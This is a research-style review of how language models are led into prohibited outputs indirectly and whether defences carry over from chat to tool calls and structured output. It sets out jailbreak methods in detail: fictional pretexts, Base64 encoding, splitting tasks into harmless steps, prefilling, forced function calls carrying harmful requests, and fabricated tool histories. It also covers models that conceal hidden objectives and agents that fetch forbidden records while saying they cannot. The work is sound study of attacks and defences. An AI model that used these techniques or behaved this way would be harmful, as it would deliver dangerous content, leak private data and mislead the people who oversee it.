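# Indirect elicitation of prohibited outputs from language models, and whether defences carry over between text, tool calls and structured output

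## Output channels, prohibited outputs and where defences sit

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer language models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a stranger's medical file. People have found many ways around these refusals, such as presenting the request as fiction, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, or asking for the answer somewhere other than the chat reply. Indirect elicitation means getting a prohibited output without openly asking for it. A prompt that asks openly is a direct request.

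An output channel is any place where a model's output appears and can have an effect: the chat reply, the arguments of a call to another program, a field in a fixed data format, code, or the reasoning trace (the working that many models write out before they answer). Models now have more of these channels than they used to, but safety work developed around the chat reply. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which test only written behaviour. One cannot tell from chat results whether a defence that works there will also work for a database query.

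### How a stream of tokens becomes a reply, a call or a record

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special stop token. This loop is the same whether the model is writing a chat reply or a database command. The program that reads the output tells them apart by marker tokens, which the model also writes.

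In the harmony format, which OpenAI uses for its open-weight gpt-oss models, each message begins with a header. In the model's own messages, the header carries one of three labels. "Final" marks text for the user, "analysis" marks reasoning, and "commentary" marks most calls to outside functions, with the function's name alongside. OpenAI calls these labels "channels", a narrower use of the term than the one here. The model ends with one stop token when it has finished answering and another when it calls a function. A few tokens at the start and end of a message therefore determine whether the user sees its body or other software receives it. OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis text, because it did not train the model to meet the same safety standards there as in the final answer.

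A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a five-step loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model returns a call; the application runs its own code with those arguments; the application sends back the result; the model then answers or makes another call. The model never runs the code. It receives the tools only as text, since the service inserts each tool schema (the function's name, description and argument format) into the instructions at the top of the model's context. A model that works in this loop and acts on the results is an agent.

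Code in a chat reply does nothing until somebody copies it out and runs it, whereas the application executes whatever code the model passes to a code-running tool.

Structured output is a reply that must follow a set format, usually a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of value each may hold. Describing the schema in the prompt encourages the model to follow it, but the model may still break it. To guarantee the format, the service has to block every token the schema does not allow as the model generates its reply, which is called constrained decoding. OpenAI's strict mode also applies constrained decoding to tool arguments, so one message can be both a tool call and bound by a schema.

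### What makes an output prohibited

Some content is prohibited whoever asks for it. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for model behaviour, models should obey users and developers by default, except in specific categories where they should refuse or give a safer answer. One of these categories covers help with violent acts. By contrast, a secret such as a password or an unreleased price list is ordinary text, and printing it is wrong only because of an instruction elsewhere in the context.

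An unauthorised action may involve no objectionable text. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's test settings, an assistant for clinical trials is allowed to look up a summary of side effects but not the patients' records, and the two calls differ in a single argument. Without context, a person could recognise bomb instructions but could not tell whether the query for patients' records was unauthorised.

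The output channels can be compared by following one request, in which a clerk who has no right to see patient notes asks a hospital's assistant for one patient's notes.

In chat, the model can reveal only what is already in its context. The harm lies in the text it writes, and it can decline easily because a refusal is also text.

Suppose instead that the model has a lookup function. The prohibited output is now a function name and a patient number, neither of which is confidential. The breach happens when the application runs the call and returns the patient's notes, even if the model never repeats them. The model may even fetch the notes while writing that it cannot share them, a mismatch that *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) documents across several models.

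When an application requires structured output, the model might fill in a record with fields for name, diagnosis and medication. Another program then files the record, perhaps with no person reading it. A refusal does not fit in any of these fields, so OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a separate refusal field outside the developer's schema.

### Three attackers

The clerk is a user, someone who controls only their own messages. A developer-level caller reaches the model through its programming interface and also controls the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any user message), the tool schemas, the output format, and settings such as whether the model must call a tool. OpenAI lets a caller leave that choice to the model, require at least one call, or force a call to one named function. Forcing a call removes the model's option of answering in prose. *Comparison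 requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction formally, between attacks that transform the prompt and attacks that change the system's configuration.

The third attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file for the model to read, without ever talking to the model directly. This is known as prompt injection, and the victim is usually the user.

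Model developers give these parties different levels of authority. When instructions conflict in the harmony format, system messages take priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command, with some limits that neither developers nor users can lift. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would ignore planted instructions, but it would still have to listen to callers, who have legitimate authority over formats and tools and mostly use it for routine, harmless purposes. The rest of the discussion is mainly about users and callers. Prompt injection raises the separate question of whose instruction a piece of text is, and is covered only where a defence against it is also relevant to users or callers.

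API callers can use an attack that needs a custom schema, but a hospital clerk using a chat window cannot. Anyone with an API key can act as both user and developer.

### The defences along the path

| Defence | Where it acts | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inside the model, before release | Mostly example requests paired with written refusals |
| System-prompt instructions | In the context, at every request | The developer's wording |
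| Input guard | Before the model runs | The user's messages, sometimes schemas and tool results |
| Output guard | During or after generation | The text of the reply |
| Tool-call check | Between the call and its execution | Function name, arguments, the requester's role |
| Outside permissions | In the database or operating system | The credentials behind the request |

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A guard is a separate classifier or rule that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Applications have to handle both, and they can appear differently in a response. In OpenAI's interface, a refusal by the model arrives in the refusal field, while a content filter that is triggered partway through stops the generation and may leave an incomplete record.

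Instructions in the system prompt can make forbidden tool calls much more or less common, depending on their wording. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models on requests for forbidden data and measured the share of runs with no forbidden tool call. For GPT-5.2 the share was 31% under a neutral prompt, 73% when the prompt told the model to check authorisation first, and 16% when it urged the model to use its tools freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, with shares of 80%, 95% and 74% under the same three prompts.

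They also tested rules outside the model, which blocked forbidden calls and stripped personal data from results. Under the neutral prompt, leaks of personal data into the written reply fell by between 6 and 31 percentage points. The models kept attempting forbidden calls at about the same rate, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about ten points. The main advantage of these rules is that they work whether or not the model complies. But the same rules did both the blocking and the scoring, so the result is weak evidence about harms that nobody thought to write a rule for. Permissions restrict actions and can't stop harmful text in a chat reply from reaching the reader, so defence in that channel depends entirely on the model and its guards.

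### Attack success rate

Nearly all the evidence on these defences is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the prohibited output, as scored by a stated judge. There are problems with both the share and the scoring.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published success rates usually count goals, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one comparison they examined, a new attack scored 89% with 392 attempts per goal, while an established attack scored 31% with one. If a request has even a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of goals. The best published attack on that model had scored 88%, under a slightly different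 judge. Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if the attacker can retry freely, as many can, but the result isn't comparable with a rate based on one attempt.

The judge is normally another model, and it makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both give way exactly half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of its verdicts for each. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one model, the measured rate is 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. The models would seem to differ by 14 points when they do not differ at all.

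Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges against 596 responses that people had labelled, and found accuracies from 57% to 90%. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about a sixth of the responses it flagged were not harmful. The other three judges, all general chat models, missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses. When one sentence of refusal was added before the unchanged harmful text, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts that a response was harmful. This weakness matters here because an attack through another channel can produce a refusal followed by the prohibited output.

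Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, got much worse results for the same classifier, with 45% accuracy on one model's replies to direct requests and 58% on another's, where guessing would get 50%. They had people label only outputs that a different judge had flagged as harmful, so their figures apply to those outputs and not to all replies. Disagreement between judges can still outweigh other effects. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same twelve million completions from one small model, and the success rate per completion was 4.4% under one and 0.3% under the other.

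Tool calls look easier to score than chat responses, since a program can check whether a call names a forbidden function. However, scoring the two channels differently makes them harder to compare. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) matches the harmful intent in chat and in tool use, but it scores tool calls with a parser and chat responses with a language model, so part of any gap between them could come from the scoring.

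Safety rates also depend on tool-use propensity, which is how often a model calls any tool at all, because a model that calls nothing cannot make a forbidden call. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2's safety rate rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt urged it to use tools, but most of that gain came from runs in which it stopped calling them. The rate over all runs measures the harm a deployer would see, while the rate over runs with calls comes closer to measuring whether the model tells permitted calls from forbidden ones.

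### What it means for a defence to transfer

A defence developed or tested on one output channel transfers if it also works on another. Specifically, if it lowers the attacker's true success rate in the first channel, it must also lower it in the second, for the same prohibited goals and an attacker with the same powers and number of tries. Harmless work in the second channel must go through as before, and no other channel may get worse. Whether a defence transfers can vary by model. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), fine-tuning on written refusals carried over to tool use in some models but not cleanly in others.

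A defence can fail to carry over to a new channel because it doesn't detect the harm there. For example, a filter that recognises patient notes in a reply misses the tool call that fetches them, because the call contains only a function name and a number.

A defence can also fail by blocking harmless use. A filter tightened until it stops every lookup that mentions a patient would also stop lookups by the nurse on the ward. Even hand-written rules have this problem to some degree. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of 3,887 runs on legitimate tasks, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, though in at least one of the flagged DeepSeek runs the model did request far more data than the task needed.

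A defence in one channel can move the harm to another instead of preventing it. A user who is refused in chat can get the same content through a form field, while the chat logs show only refusals. Evaluators therefore have to count an attack as successful if any channel delivers the prohibited content.

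## How indirect prompts get past a refusal in text

Most safety work has concerned the chat reply, so chat is the best place to see how refusals fail. For example, an assistant that runs a guessing game might have a system prompt containing a secret word, "moon", and an instruction to give hints but never say the word. If a player asks for the word directly, the assistant declines. The word is harmless, but the same problem arises with a password or a dangerous recipe that the model knows and should not reveal.

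The player can still get the word in several other ways, which get past different safeguards. A filter that searches replies for "moon" stops only some of them.

### Changing the reason or the form

One way is to give the assistant a reason to say the word. The player might ask for a short story in which a game-show host whispers it to a friend, claim to be testing the game before its launch, or ask the assistant to play a character who can't keep secrets. The filter would still catch the word in all three cases, but refusal training may fail because developers also train models to follow instructions and stay in character, and refusing would conflict with that training.

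Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, built two attacks on this principle. In one, the user asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. In the other, the user sets style rules that exclude the words refusals normally contain. When they replaced the cheerful phrase with a neutral greeting, the first attack no longer worked on GPT-4, and when they reversed the style rules, the second produced no prohibited answers. Ordinary persuasion can work too. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, a survey by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes earlier work in which 40 persuasion techniques did better than automated searches for adversarial strings, and in which stronger models may have been easier to persuade.

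The player can also change the form of the answer instead of the reason for the request, for example by asking for the word in Polish, with its letters reversed, or as the answer to a programming exercise, so that the filter finds nothing. Changing the form can also get past refusal training if the training examples were mostly in plain language. Wei and colleagues encoded whole requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-4 could decode it and answered requests that it refused in English. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, but doing both was by far the most effective.

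Across three models from early 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3), attacks of these two types succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested. They succeeded on all 32 prompts that Wei and colleagues drew from the developers' safety testing. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have trained later models against many of the same tricks. A model's resistance to one type of attack is also weak evidence that it will resist another. When Wu and colleagues ran seven attack methods against GPT and DeepSeek models, the DeepSeek models partly resisted the automated, optimisation-driven ones but gave way more easily to prompts people wrote by hand.

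Code-like wrapping affects models that only judge requests, as well as those that answer them. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, embedded harmful requests in a data structure, presented them as a programming question, and asked three small models whether each prompt was harmful. The models caught between 50% and 70% of them. When the models first copied out all the readable text without the structure and then assessed each piece separately, they caught between 87% and 100%. The same step-by-step reasoning without the copying raised detection by only 2 to 11 points, so most of the improvement came from extracting the text from the structure.

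The judges could therefore recognise the harm, but did so less often when a data structure surrounded it. With the copying step, they wrongly flagged between 3% and 12% of harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas did not test the step on harmless prompts containing large data structures, where they would expect the most false alarms.

### Splitting a request into harmless parts

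A patient player can work out the word without a story or a code. They can ask how many letters it has, whether the thing is visible at night, and whether the word rhymes with "spoon". The assistant may answer all of these questions, because they ask for the kind of hints it is supposed to give.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the same procedure for serious misuse. A helper model divides a prohibited task into questions, the target model answers them one by one, and the attacker combines the answers. The attacker doesn't need to disguise anything because each question is harmless on its own. This gets past safeguards that assess one request at a time, including refusal training and most guards.

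The best recent evidence concerns agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a messaging system. The tasks include data theft, invoice tampering and falsifying audit logs. Each is a chain of dependent steps, so no single action completes it. A language model rewrote each task as separate instructions, six on average, with the aim of keeping each action apart from the detail that made it harmful. Three guard models, shown these instructions one at a time, rated about 97% of them harmless.

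Seven models attempted each task twice, once as a single open request and once in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, as if the attacker were using a new account each time, so only the state of the files and databases linked the parts.

| | Whole task | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, six models | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Refusals, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Task fully completed, six models | 0–3% | 43–68% |
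| Task fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

The six models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, all from 2026. They can fairly be called well trained to refuse direct requests, but that training did very little when a request was split into parts. The scoring also favours the models, because a task counted as refused if the model refused at any point in the series.

Smaller steps are easier to carry out as well as less suspicious, so some of the rise in completion rates reflects easier work. To check that the undivided tasks were hard, Kothamasu and colleagues gave them to a small model with its refusals removed, which refused none of them but completed none either. When agents failed to finish divided tasks, between 68% and 97% of the failures came from mistakes rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude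 Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. If so, the stronger models' lower rates are not a sign of better safeguards, and they could rise as the models improve. The researchers ran the larger models only once, having found little variation between runs of the smaller ones.

An agent can also do harm through a series of tool calls that are each permitted. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a model that queries a list of patients and a medication database separately, then combines the results into information it should not disclose. Their own rules check each call alone and so would allow both queries.

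Li, He and colleagues (2025), cited by Cartagena and Teixeira, generated 483 chains of tool calls in *STAC* in which every call but the last looked harmless. Eight agents built on models of the GPT-4.1 generation carried out the final step in 91% of cases on average. However, the attacker in these tests knew the full contents of the simulated environment, and the earlier turns of the conversation were fabricated. On live tools, where the attacker had to find out what the environment contained, the rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%. Splitting the task into steps also doesn't account for all of the 91%, because in a subset of the cases, asking for the final step in a single message worked 73% of the time, compared with 95% after the harmless-looking steps.

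Li and colleagues then tried defences written into the system prompt. The instruction with the largest immediate effect was for GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. It cut the attacker's success rate on the first attempt at the final step from 87% to 59%, but the rate was back to 87% by the third attempt. A defence built from lessons of earlier attacks had a more lasting effect but still left the rate at 78%.

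Kothamasu and colleagues mention another approach, in which the provider keeps a record of each user's recent requests and checks them together. They point out that an attacker can get around it by using several accounts or several companies' models.

### Hints, and answers that someone else has begun

Hints are the hardest leak to prevent in the guessing game because the assistant is supposed to give them. The hint "It pulls the tides" would pass any filter and breaks no instruction, but it reveals the word.

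Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, measured how much models leak in this way, and compared methods of getting the rest out. Their aim was to help auditors find out what a model is concealing, but an attacker could use most of the same methods. They trained models to hold three kinds of secret:

- **A secret word.** A version of Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about one word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") and to deflect demands for it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.
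- **A hidden instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B received an ordinary question along with a second instruction in Base64, such as to answer as a limerick. It learned to follow both and never reveal what the second one was.
- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma 2 9B learned to answer as if the user were a woman, or in a second copy a man, while denying that it knew.

In tests of whether they had learned their secrets, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts. A smaller model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and guessed the secret from one exchange. For the word and the gender, it made one guess, and the researchers report how often that guess was right. For the hidden instruction, it made five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real instruction.

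The auditor named the secret word 42% of the time when the exchange was an ordinary request for a hint and 1% of the time when it was a demand to reveal the word. Training against direct requests had worked, but the model still gave the word away during its normal task.

Cywiński and colleagues then tried several ways of improving on a direct demand:

| Method | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
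|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demand alone | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Start the model's answer for it | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| Show many examples of secrets given away | 2% | 18 | 56% |
| Add noise to the model's internal activations | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| Sample with more randomness | 2% | 23 | 60% |
| Best tool for reading internal activations | 4% | 52 | 87% |

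Random guessing would get 50% on gender, so the examples, the noise and the extra randomness achieved little anywhere. The long list of examples may have failed only because the models could not take in a long enough list.

In prefilling, the caller writes the first few words of the model's reply, up to the point where the secret would come next, and the model continues from there. The caller can also have the model write the user's message, because training taught the model to keep the secret in the assistant's replies and had much less effect on the user messages it writes. Both methods need control over how the conversation reaches the model. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, and some developer interfaces allow prefilling, but a player typing into a chat window can only ask the model to begin in a certain way.

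Even prefilling did not reliably elicit the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the word's English token. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language notably improved the success rate. Tools that read the model's internal activations also did badly after a direct demand for the word, probably because a model can refuse without representing the word internally. When the model was giving hints, three of the four tools raised the auditor's success from 42% to about 85%.

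These were fairly small models, each taught a single secret through one round of fine-tuning, whereas the game assistant has the word in its instructions. The figures are therefore better evidence of which methods work than of how often they would work on a commercial system.

### Two explanations

Wei and colleagues proposed that refusals fail for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it has abilities that safety training didn't cover, such as reading Base64. Wei and colleagues mention unusual output formats, such as JSON, among the things safety training may miss.

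They expected neither problem to disappear with scale, because a larger model has the same conflicting aims and may have more abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second reason by combining attacks that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination falls outside what the model was trained on. The test doesn't fully separate the two reasons, because a combination could also succeed by adding several pressures to comply at once.

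Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offered a more mechanical explanation, in which refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of the answer. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the untrained base models. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they measured at each position $k$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

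where $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer already written. The quantity is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model behaved much like the base model.

Two further experiments support this. Qi and colleagues made base models, which have had no safety training, begin their answers with a stock refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers from Llama 2 fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they instead gave the safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

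The explanation also covers attacks that look different. Asking the model to open with agreement is an indirect way to choose its first tokens. Sampling repeatedly works because eventually a reply does not open with a refusal. This may help explain why Chouldechova and colleagues succeeded so often with plain requests to Llama 2.

Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. People who write example replies don't start giving harmful instructions and then stop to refuse. Later training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, but a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would teach it to recover. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and training on them often made the models more resistant to these attacks.

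None of this explains the split requests or the hints. The assistant has no reason to refuse a question about the number of letters, so it isn't failing to apply a refusal it learned. More refusal training could stop these leaks only by making the assistant refuse harmless questions too, unless the training also taught it to consider what the questions reveal together.

### What the explanations predict outside chat

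Suppose the game assistant can also search for a picture to go with each hint. It writes a careful hint to the player but sends the search term "moon" to the picture service. Each explanation implies a different way to prevent this.

If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the model fails because its training contained few examples of withholding information from a tool, and adding more should fix it. Competing objectives would be harder to fix this way, because the search still needs a term and the hint still needs a picture, however many similar cases the model has seen. If refusal depends on the first few tokens, the model fails because a tool call starts with a function name where "I'm sorry" would normally go. The call should then behave rather like a prefilled answer, and a model that writes some prose before it acts should do better.

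In Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark, the undivided tasks were openly harmful requests to agents with tools, and six of the seven models refused nearly all of them and completed almost none. So refusals learned mainly from text, or from whatever agent training the developers have since added, carry over to a setting with tools when the request is plain and the model is free to answer in words. This is partial evidence against a strong version of mismatched generalisation, in which refusals fail anywhere outside chat. It fits the first-tokens explanation better, since the agents could open with a refusal. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the tasks, so how well refusals carry over varies a great deal between models.

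The experiment with the data structures instead suggests a gap in what the models had learned to recognise. The judges there only had to label a prompt, so missing the first tokens of a refusal could not explain why they overlooked harm that they recognised in plain text. If a model filling in function arguments or a record has the same gap, getting it to start with a few words of prose will not be enough to protect it.

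Prefilling failed to extract the secret word, although a simple version of the first-tokens explanation predicts that it would work on all three kinds of secret. It failed because training had suppressed one particular token throughout the answer. A translation got around part of this protection, and protection of this kind would not stop a tool call that reveals the secret without using that token.

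How far training generalises also depends on what it teaches. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in its system prompt, told it to keep the objective confidential, and assigned it long tasks with tools or a simulated user. Planting an admission in an earlier turn recovered none of the objective's details. This is a weaker attack than prefilling the current answer, which OpenAI's interface did not allow. They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short question-and-answer exchanges in which it sometimes gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. When questioned after the same long tasks, the fine-tuned model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It almost never claimed a hidden objective when it had none.

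The training exchanges contained no tools, secrets or instructions to conceal anything. Even so, a small amount of this chat training changed what the model said when it was interrogated in text after many turns of tool use. The training did not make the model any less likely to carry out the hidden objective.

More recent work has refined the first-tokens explanation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers still loses much of its effect after the opening tokens. Training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly overall and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, and it made the models more resistant to prefilling. So the weakness seems to come from how developers usually train refusals, and they can reduce it.

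In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers paused a model at various points in a harmful answer, inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's message, and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. The further the harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the state distinguished it from a harmless one. This distinction was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. So a model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful, without that affecting the next word.

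Tool calls have their own opening tokens, and it would be useful to know whether the same signal appears there. Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that choosing a tool and writing a reply depend on partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training has mostly shaped the process for writing replies. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed only the models' behaviour.

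## Prohibited text inside function arguments

A model writes the arguments of a function call. Some arguments allow little choice, such as the place and temperature units for a weather function in OpenAI's guide. Others, such as the body of an email, can be any text of any length. A model that refuses to write a threatening letter in chat might still write one in the body of an email.

In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models write prohibited text inside function arguments. An attacker with developer-level access needs only the start of the function-calling loop, where the caller sends the function definitions and the model writes the arguments.

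The model returns function arguments as text, which the attacker can read without running anything, so the function doesn't have to exist. A filter that checks only chat replies has nothing to inspect if there is no reply. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to get past GPT-4's refusals with three specially designed functions, all of which failed. They think the functions failed because the earlier researchers put the harmful request in the arguments and looked for the answer in the final reply.

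Developers can leave less room for prohibited text by limiting arguments to fixed lists of values where possible and having the application fill in anything it already knows. OpenAI recommends both for reliability, but a field that accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" also can't hold a recipe for explosives. Strict mode does much less for a free-text field, because it guarantees only that the field contains text. These measures don't help when the attacker writes the function definitions.

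### Forced calls and the 2024 experiment

Wu and colleagues put the harmful request in a function's description, under a fictional pretext, and used an API setting to force the model to call that function. They tested 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on six models, and used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. With one attempt per request, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on average, ranging from 58% to 98% across models. With up to five attempts, the average was 97%.

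On every model, the five-attempt version of the function attack beat three earlier attacks that hide a request in a code-completion task. With a single attempt, its lead was less clear. One of the code attacks scored 92% on GPT-4o, against 80% for the function attack, and the two tied at 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date. The controls are still useful because they separate some of the possible causes. In one, the researchers let the model decide whether to call the function, and in the other they moved the function definition into the user's message and ran the model as an ordinary chatbot.

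| Success within five attempts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced call | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Model free to call or not | 2% | 34% | 32% |
| Same material in chat | 12% | 0% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that developers gave models less safety training on function arguments than on chat replies. Their evidence is the drop in compliance between the first row, where the model had to call the function, and the last, where it answered in chat. But moving to chat changes two things at once, because the answer no longer goes into an argument and the model can also refuse in words. In the middle row, the model could still write the argument but was free to decline. Claude and Gemini complied much more often in that setting than in chat, which suggests weaker protection in arguments. GPT-4o complied with only one request in 50,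 compared with six in 50 in chat, so for that model forcing the call explains nearly all of the drop.

Even the results for Claude and Gemini call for caution. A function definition pasted into a chat message is an odd prompt, and an attack written for chat might have worked better. Some attacks in the middle row may also have failed because the model ignored the function, not because it recognised any harm.

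The second proposed cause is the forced call. When the researchers removed it, the success rate fell by 54 to 96 percentage points. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Define tools* that its interface forces a call by prefilling the start of the model's message. The model then writes no prose before the call, even if the prompt asks for some. The prefilling attack on chat replies uses the same operation.

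The third cause is missing filters. Gemini's interface had a safety filter that stopped 34% and 30% of the harmful requests in two of the code-based attacks, but none in the function attack. Wu and colleagues treat this cause as secondary, because a filter doesn't make the model itself any safer. It also has the weakest evidence of the three, which comes from one provider's filter and from attacks that differed in wording as well as in channel. Providers have started to filter tool calls too. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* now lists them among the points where its classifiers can check for harm, as a preview feature for agents.

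Prohibited text written in a function argument can also appear in the chat reply. When the researchers had GPT-4o repeat the argument in its final answer, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests with one attempt and 96% within five, almost the same as for the arguments alone. So once the model had written the text, it rarely declined to repeat it. They also built a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user can configure) around such a function, and it gave prohibited answers to all 50 requests. The person who sets up a chatbot like this needs control over the functions, but the people who use it don't.

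### Giving the model a way to refuse

Wu and colleagues then added a short note telling the model to check whether the function was safe and, if not, to write an apology as the argument. Placing the note at the end of the function description cut the attack's success rate to 0% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 100% to 10% on an older version of GPT-4. Placing it at the end of the user's message worked equally well on three of the models, but cut the rate on GPT-4o only from 98% to 50%.

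This result narrows the second explanation. A model can still refuse inside the argument of a forced call, but these models rarely did so without the note. An apology there also causes a problem, because the application expects data. An email function, for example, would send the apology to the recipient.

The provider would have to insert the note, because in this scenario the attacker writes both the function description and the user's message. The experiment also covered only one attack function, did not include an attacker trying to get around the note, and did not measure how often the note made models refuse harmless calls.

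Wu and colleagues also discuss preventing callers from forcing function calls, though they note that developers would then have to write more careful prompts to get reliable behaviour. Anthropic has since done this for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which return an error if a caller tries to force a call. The smaller Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls. Anthropic suggests that developers instead name the tool in their instructions or use a strict format. OpenAI still offers forced calls.

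### Newer models and longer exchanges

Later work shows that an attack can succeed without removing the model's option to refuse. In *Beyond the Prompt* (July 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked six commercial models through function calls while leaving them able to answer with a written refusal. Their method builds up an invented history of calls and results that makes the prohibited text look like something a legitimate workflow needs. Its average success rate across the six models was 99.7% on one benchmark of 50 harmful requests and 98.3% on another of 100.

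They also reran the 2024 attack, tried the new one as an ordinary conversation without function calling, and tested a defence. The defence is a system prompt instruction telling the model to examine the whole exchange, including function definitions and tool results, and to refuse anything that disguises a violation. The table gives success rates on the first benchmark.

| Model | 2024 attack | 2026 attack | 2026 attack without function calling | 2026 attack against the defence |
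|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The 2024 attack still works on most of these models two years later. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resist it better, and on the second benchmark it succeeded against Claude only 5% of the time. That resistance did not extend to the longer attack through the same channel.

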